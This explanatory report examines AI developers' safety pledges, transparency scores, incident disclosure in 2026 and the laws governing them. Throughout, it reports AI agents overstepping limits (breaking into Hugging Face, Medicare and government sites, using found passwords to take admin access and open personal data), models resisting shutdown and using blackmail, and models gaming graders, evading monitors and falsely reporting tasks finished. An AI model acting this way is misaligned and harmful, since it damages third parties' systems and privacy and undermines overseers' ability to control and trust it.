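Some older promises are easier to check than Anthropic's six-week delay because they set a quantity or a deadline, or required a company to publish a document.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

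*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people who said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter and gave the team far less, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, as reported by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

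Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk at the time. Leike made a milder complaint under his own name, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model, but the passages Kahn quoted from their reply don't mention the 20%.

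OpenAI may not have broken the promise, depending on how the 20% was meant to be counted. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained this to the team. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the 20% in the fourth year. OpenAI was far behind on the first two readings. On the third, a share of 1% to 2% was on schedule, and most of the 20% isn't due until the year ending in July 2027.

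OpenAI could still easily meet the third version, since a fifth of the computing it had secured by mid-2023 is a small part of what it uses now. It would need to publish how much computing it has used for this research since then. But it disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the computing, which makes it hard to believe that the company was saving most of the 20% for later.

### Late and missing reports

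In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would report on significant new public models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model's safety and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and the commitment has no exception for experiments. After the card appeared, one outside expert told TechCrunch that it was too sparse to show whether Google was keeping its promises.

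OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4 but not as good as the best models of 2025, so OpenAI had promised a report on it only if "the current industry frontier" in the White House text means the frontier as of July 2023. In May 2025, the company opened a web page with safety test results for its models, which was useful but less than a full report.

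xAI, which never joined the White House commitments, had only a draft framework ready for the Seoul deadline of February 2025. The draft covered only future models, and xAI said a final version would follow within three months. That made it due by 10 May. xAI published it on 20 August, 102 days late, and gave no public reason. In the meantime it had released Grok 4, its most powerful model, without a safety report or a finished framework. It published Grok 4's model card six weeks after the release.

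In October 2024, Anthropic reported a much smaller lapse that outsiders could not have discovered otherwise. It had finished a set of tests three days after the deadline in its policy.

Meta has promised to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 but had published no such description by early June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta hadn't set a deadline, so the description wasn't late, and Meta could postpone it indefinitely.

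A company can also disclose that it is not following its own framework closely. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it treated as High risk for hacking, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework prescribes. OpenAI argued that the model didn't need them because it couldn't work alone for long periods, but acknowledged having no robust test of that ability. Because OpenAI disclosed this decision, members of Congress were able to challenge it six months later.

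### Who published a safety framework

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments and four joined later. By August 2025, twelve companies had published a safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All five main developers now have one. Two other signatories, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

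The Midas Project (2025), which tracks the Seoul commitments, found a week after the deadline that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. This is a strict standard, because a company that published a detailed framework but left out one element would fail, just as a company that published nothing would.

The Future of Life Institute also tried to record whether companies had put their frameworks into practice. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially done so, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on what the company claimed in its answer to a survey.

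### Two scoring systems

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main model. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into the model, such as data and electricity, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover how people use it. A company can gain more points by disclosing how it acquired its training data (twelve indicators) than by disclosing the model's risks and the safeguards trained into it (ten indicators).

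The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains for nine companies. They gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The Institute averages the grades in each domain, counting an A+ as 4.3, and then averages the six domain scores.

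| Developer | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google | 47 | 41 | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | D | F (0.65) |

The Safety Index covers Google DeepMind, not all of Google. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in its text, so the fall in OpenAI's grade since winter may only reflect rounding.

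#### Has transparency got worse?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that companies' average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the drop came from a change in which companies were scored. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only about six points, from 55 to 49. Four newcomers, including xAI, scored 32 or less, and some of the highest scorers of 2024 were not in the 2025 edition.

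The researchers also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. That may explain the small drops at Anthropic and Google, but it probably doesn't explain why Meta lost nearly half its points. A high score was still possible, since IBM rose from 64 to 95. In some cases, companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish.

The share of companies that agreed to the researchers' request for a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting reports, so the researchers gathered its information themselves. It still scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, which submitted reports. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that a company's disclosures depend mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, and that the industry as a whole faces little pressure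 to be more or less transparent.

One of the index's lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this in the paper and added that the scores were already final, that he did no further work on the index and that a colleague had reviewed his contributions. OpenAI has not published that much detail about any of Altman's recusals.

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 edition of the Transparency Index in October 2026, so the index scores in the table are older than any model released in 2026.

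Between the winter and summer editions of the Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. For the first time, xAI did not answer the Institute's survey. The reviewers criticised four of the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

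#### Do the scores reward safety or paperwork?

A company can score well on disclosure while building a dangerous model. It earns the point for publishing an alarming test result even if it then releases the model, while a company that tests more carefully but keeps the results private earns nothing. Exame similarly notes that the Transparency Index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is.

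The objection is weaker against the Safety Index, whose reviewers also consider harm that has already happened. xAI got an F for current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Information sharing is only one of the six domains. It raises the leaders' averages, but judging by their letter grades, the five developers would rank in the same order without it.

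Much of the evidence for the other domains still comes from documents the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the grades as certificates of how safely a model performs in use. The Institute also runs its own campaigns. It organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed it. Another records whether the company answered the Institute's survey.

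The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Five weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may well have had the best tests in the industry, but good tests for dangerous abilities don't guarantee that a company can contain the model during testing.

Publication still matters, because outsiders can't find the faults in a test they have never seen. The scores are best read as a rough guide to how much a company lets others check. Readers need more than a high score to accept a company's assurances, though a low score is a reason to distrust them.

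### How quickly the companies reported the 2026 incidents

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told the Institute in its survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The law imposes some duties of its own. Anthropic had a written procedure for reporting to the authorities. Google aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk that Google hadn't contained. Meta planned to update its published report on a model after a major incident. The Institute found no such policy at xAI. As the Institute describes them, none of these policies included a promise to tell the organisation whose systems an AI agent had entered.

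The promise to publish system cards didn't cover these events either, because they happened while companies were still training or testing their models. OpenAI said one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype it had never meant to release, so the promise might never have required a report on that model.

The table gives the dates for the incidents on which there is most to go on. A dash marks a date that isn't established.

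| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told the victim | When the public learned, and from whom | Delay from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI, that its agents did it | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's part |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | By 24 September; first source unclear | Up to 98 days |
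| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | — | — | Late September, from the press | — |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July, from Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day. By then, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent, so OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet.

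The Australian case looks worse. The agent reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, 84 days before OpenAI told the government. The story was public by 24 September, when a newsletter ran a headline about the delay (Linford, 2026, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*). The date OpenAI discovered the incident is missing, and it matters most for judging the company. If that was 9 September, OpenAI told Australia at once and its failure was in monitoring. If it knew in July, it left the government unaware for weeks that an AI agent had been in a health system.

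American officials may have been in a similar position. Press reports in September, citing security researchers and a person familiar with the events, revealed that OpenAI's agents had interfered with websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the SEC. OpenAI confirmed the incidents at Commerce and the SEC, according to Republic World's *OpenAI's Agents Meddled With US Govt Sites*. The company hadn't known about the interference when it happened. Investors will want to see how OpenAI describes the SEC incident in its prospectus.

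*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its own incidents. The July announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, when every developer had a strong reason to search its records, and at least three months after the earliest breach, in April. It was also incomplete, since Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic discovered each breach, so they can't tell whether it was slower than OpenAI to detect the breaches or to disclose them.

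The table does not include Google or Meta. OpenAI's claim that every major laboratory had found the same problem is weak evidence about either company, because OpenAI made it in its response to California's lawsuit. A fair comparison would need the same dates from both.

#### Why OpenAI says it was slow

Altman admitted in late September that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". He said the company had petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of records of its agents' activity to search and wanted to understand events before describing them. It was starting with the most serious cases and working with the organisations affected. He added that if an agent had found a weakness in another company's system, that company should decide whether to reveal it.

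OpenAI also said it would notify a third party if its models might have bypassed the party's security controls or made an online service less available, or if their misbehaviour had otherwise harmed the party's website. By late September it had notified dozens of organisations on these grounds, and the review was still going on. OpenAI said that most of the cases it had found were minor and that a notice didn't necessarily mean a significant security incident.

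An early report based on a fraction of the records could be wrong, and publishing another organisation's unrepaired weakness would help criminals. These are good reasons to take time over a full public account, but much weaker reasons to delay a private notice. OpenAI could tell an organisation that an agent may have entered its systems on a certain date, and promise details later. The organisation could then check its own records before it deleted them.

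Altman's explanation also depends on how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents. If OpenAI had to search months of records to find the events, it didn't notice them when they occurred. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring, which should shorten future delays if it works.

### What could outsiders verify?

The organisations whose systems the agents entered can check part of OpenAI's account against their own records. Hugging Face's records, for example, should show when the agents entered and what they accessed. Only OpenAI's records could show why the agents did it, how many took part or whether anyone at OpenAI saw a warning.

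Outside evaluators have filled some of the gap. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports on the attack alongside OpenAI's own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a test's scoring worked, rather than looking for the answers, as first explained. Hiding the answers more securely therefore wouldn't remove the motive for a repeat. OpenAI has since chosen METR as one of its embedded assessors, which should give METR better access but also gives it a working relationship with OpenAI that frank criticism could damage.

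Two further incidents happened while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was running its own tests of an OpenAI model, so it didn't have to rely on OpenAI to learn about them. It made them public on 4 August. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also told the Institute that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Testers who finish that late can't warn a company about dangers to its own staff and systems during the first weeks of internal use.

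On 10 August, 29 Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the Hugging Face attack and answer 23 questions within two weeks. They wanted to know when OpenAI first learned of the attack, when it contacted Hugging Face and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. OpenAI published its technical report two days after the deadline.

The members had good reason to ask for the logs, since a company's summary of its own failure is likely to be more favourable to the company than the full record. But publishing the full logs could expose weaknesses in other organisations' systems and show attackers how to exploit them. An evaluator with complete access could instead confirm the dates and publish them without the technical details.

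In one of the 23 questions, the members asked how many times in the past year OpenAI's internal models had acted outside their permitted limits, and how many of those incidents the company had disclosed to a government, an affected party or the public. The two numbers would show how many incidents OpenAI had not disclosed and what share it had, which neither index reports.

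## What must the companies disclose by law, and has the law been enforced?

Members of Congress asked OpenAI how many incidents it had not disclosed, but their letter had no legal force, so OpenAI was free to ignore it. California and the European Union, however, now require developers to publish or report much of what they used to offer voluntarily, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their risks to investors. As of early December 2026, no fine or finding of a breach under any of the four AI laws was public.

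### The four AI laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with companies under the same control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All five developers should qualify as large.

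New York replaced much of its RAISE Act with text similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which also follows California's law closely.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

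| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million of revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus an audit report | A summary of training data; under the code, safety documents go to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
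| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who verifies | A state office reviews incident reports | The same | The same, plus an independent auditor every year | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
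| When it applies | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version of the bill from before it became law. All three states also give a developer only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

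The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in November 2026, a $1 million penalty equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The EU's 3% penalty would be $1.5 billion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90%.

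#### Which incidents count

The three states define a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly than most people would. In the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, an incident counts only if it involves one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
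- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and no one has shown that it caused anything like $1 billion of damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards that total. So OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if its agents had deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls. The agent that reached Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't have triggered a report. New York's 72-hour deadline will make no difference to incidents like these, because New York uses the same definition.

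OpenAI may have reported the attack anyway. Outsiders can't find out, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027.

Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover internal use, which the old promise of system cards did not, but they are confidential too.

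None of the three state laws requires a developer to disclose its leaders' outside investments. New York's law and the Illinois bill come closest, requiring a private developer such as OpenAI to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it and who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only holders of 50% or more.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits starting in 2030, which would have given the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators left the audits out of the final law.

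According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois auditor must examine whether the developer has obeyed the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure that it does. Under the bill, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require that they stay on its premises and forbid copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

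The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor also checks only whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. If xAI's framework allows it to release a model that lies 49% of the time on a test, an auditor could report full compliance after such a release. But an audit could settle many factual disputes that outsiders can't, such as whether OpenAI put GPT-4 Turbo through its internal safety review.

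### How a voluntary policy became a duty

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days in 2024. Missing it today could bring a penalty of up to $1 million if the deadline were in the company's California framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds for them.

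But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve the reasons, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to wait for adequate safeguards. It published the new policy and explained the change the same day, sooner than SB 53 would have required.

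The duty to give reasons still has some value. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs to test for, by the time its models needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had set rough thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's main version history didn't mention dropping the promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. SB 53 would require the company to publish a justification for a change like this if the change was material, and the company would be the first to judge whether it was.

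A company may also treat its best-known safety policy as separate from the framework the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the voluntary policy might also count, though no court has decided whether it does.

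### Do the laws encourage vague policies?

Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "regularly". If both go four months without testing, only the first has broken the law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less, or to keep its strictest rules in internal documents.

California requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and how it responds to incidents. New York requires companies to describe the same subjects "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law, and lets its new office write further rules. A developer that operates in both states will probably write one framework to the stricter standard. The EU has more power than either state because its AI Office can ask for the evidence behind a framework and object if the safeguards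 are inadequate.

There isn't yet good evidence that SB 53 has made policies vaguer. Anthropic's policy became less binding soon after the law took effect, but the company blamed competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added exceptions to their own policies in 2025, before the law applied. A $1 million penalty also gives companies little reason to rewrite a policy, though they may fear the publicity and private lawsuits that could follow a finding against them. If the incentive proves harmful, legislators could write minimum safeguards into the law, so that a company would gain little by promising less.

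### What Anthropic had to tell its investors

Securities law covers anything that matters to investors, so it can bring out facts that the AI laws don't cover. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, and its directors may be liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. The right to sue applies to the version in force when the shares go on sale. Anthropic noted on the cover of its October prospectus that the document was incomplete and might change.

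Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in that prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

#### Misaligned models

Anthropic wrote that AI models could "resist shutdown" and use blackmail to stay in operation, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. It also disclosed that models, including its own, had already tried to manipulate the systems that grade or oversee them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic admitted that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

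Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* listed more examples from Anthropic and the wider industry, in which models got around network restrictions, gave themselves permissions and reported tasks as finished without checking the results. Anthropic relies on lagging indicators to track how fast AI is speeding up its own research, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

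#### Real intrusions

Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours. An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One early model, stuck on an impossible task, found a password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight in these cases.

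NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* called these failures "previously undisclosed", which is doubtful, since Anthropic had announced breaches of three organisations in July.

#### A catastrophe that nobody could insure

Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. It was describing an incident far larger than $1 billion in damage, the point at which California calls a risk catastrophic. Anthropic could pay for $1 billion of damage itself, since it had about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

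Shareholders would not have to pay for damage beyond what Anthropic and its insurers can cover. Someone who bought a share for $83 can lose at most $83, and the remaining damage would fall on the victims or on governments. A prospectus is written for investors, whose losses are limited in this way, so it may leave out much that the public would want to know.

#### How the prospectus compares with Anthropic's public statements

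Anthropic's leaders and staff have described the danger more starkly in public statements than the company did in its prospectus. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but press accounts of it mention no probability or date. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is very serious, accused the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

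On the other hand, Anthropic gave investors a detailed account of failures that had already occurred, which is better evidence than a forecast. It also told them it had delayed its next model's training to protect the model against theft. Amodei added alignment as a reason in his November essay, and both explanations may be true.

#### What a risk factor proves

Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers include nearly every risk they can think of, because leaving out a warning can cost a company a great deal in court and adding an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. Anthropic's warning about human extinction therefore doesn't show how likely the company thinks extinction is, and 93 pages of risks don't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than SpaceX.

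A warning also doesn't show that the company has the risk under control. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that they will be right. That admission protects Anthropic if a release goes wrong, but readers learn little from it about how carefully the company makes those decisions.

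Statements about past events are much more useful. Federal appeals judges let shareholders sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 for warning that data problems "could" occur when, the shareholders alleged, they already had. Companies therefore have a strong reason to disclose incidents like Anthropic's intrusions if they matter to investors.

An event can do serious harm without mattering much to investors. An intrusion that cripples a small charity might never affect the share price of a company worth $2 trillion. Alphabet is so large that a problem at Google DeepMind might not be material to it either. OpenAI does not have to publish a prospectus until it lists its shares, but it would probably have to describe the Hugging Face attack then.

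### Allegations and investigations

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that, in the group's reading, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires for a model with High hacking risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the framework requires those safeguards only for a model that can also work alone for long periods.

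The dispute shows how unclear wording can help a company. But if the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI can't defend itself by claiming good faith, because SB 53 makes that exception for misleading statements, not for failing to follow a framework.

The Midas Project can't take the matter to court, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. By early December the attorney general had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex or said that he had cleared OpenAI. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, according to Wilson Sonsini. California does let employees who deal with safety incidents sue over retaliation.

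California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, using its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Those laws allow a court to order changes at the company, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only a civil penalty. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may also have made it a poor fit for the case. The suit is the most serious legal action so far, but the state's allegations remain unproven.

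The European Commission has sent requests for information, which mean only that it wants to know more. It can fine a company that gives a false or incomplete answer. If the answers raise concerns, the Commission can test a model, order better safeguards or take the model off the European market.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, which could include breaking a published safety promise. However, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and more often obtains an order that makes later breaches expensive.

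An inquiry by 42 state attorneys general concerns users' safety and what happens to their data. Separately, ten Republican attorneys general sent the SEC a letter asking it to examine Altman's investments. A settlement of the inquiry might change how companies protect children or store conversations, but it would probably not reveal who at OpenAI approved the agreements with Helion.

The state laws may not last in their present form. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the states' rules with a weaker law, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.
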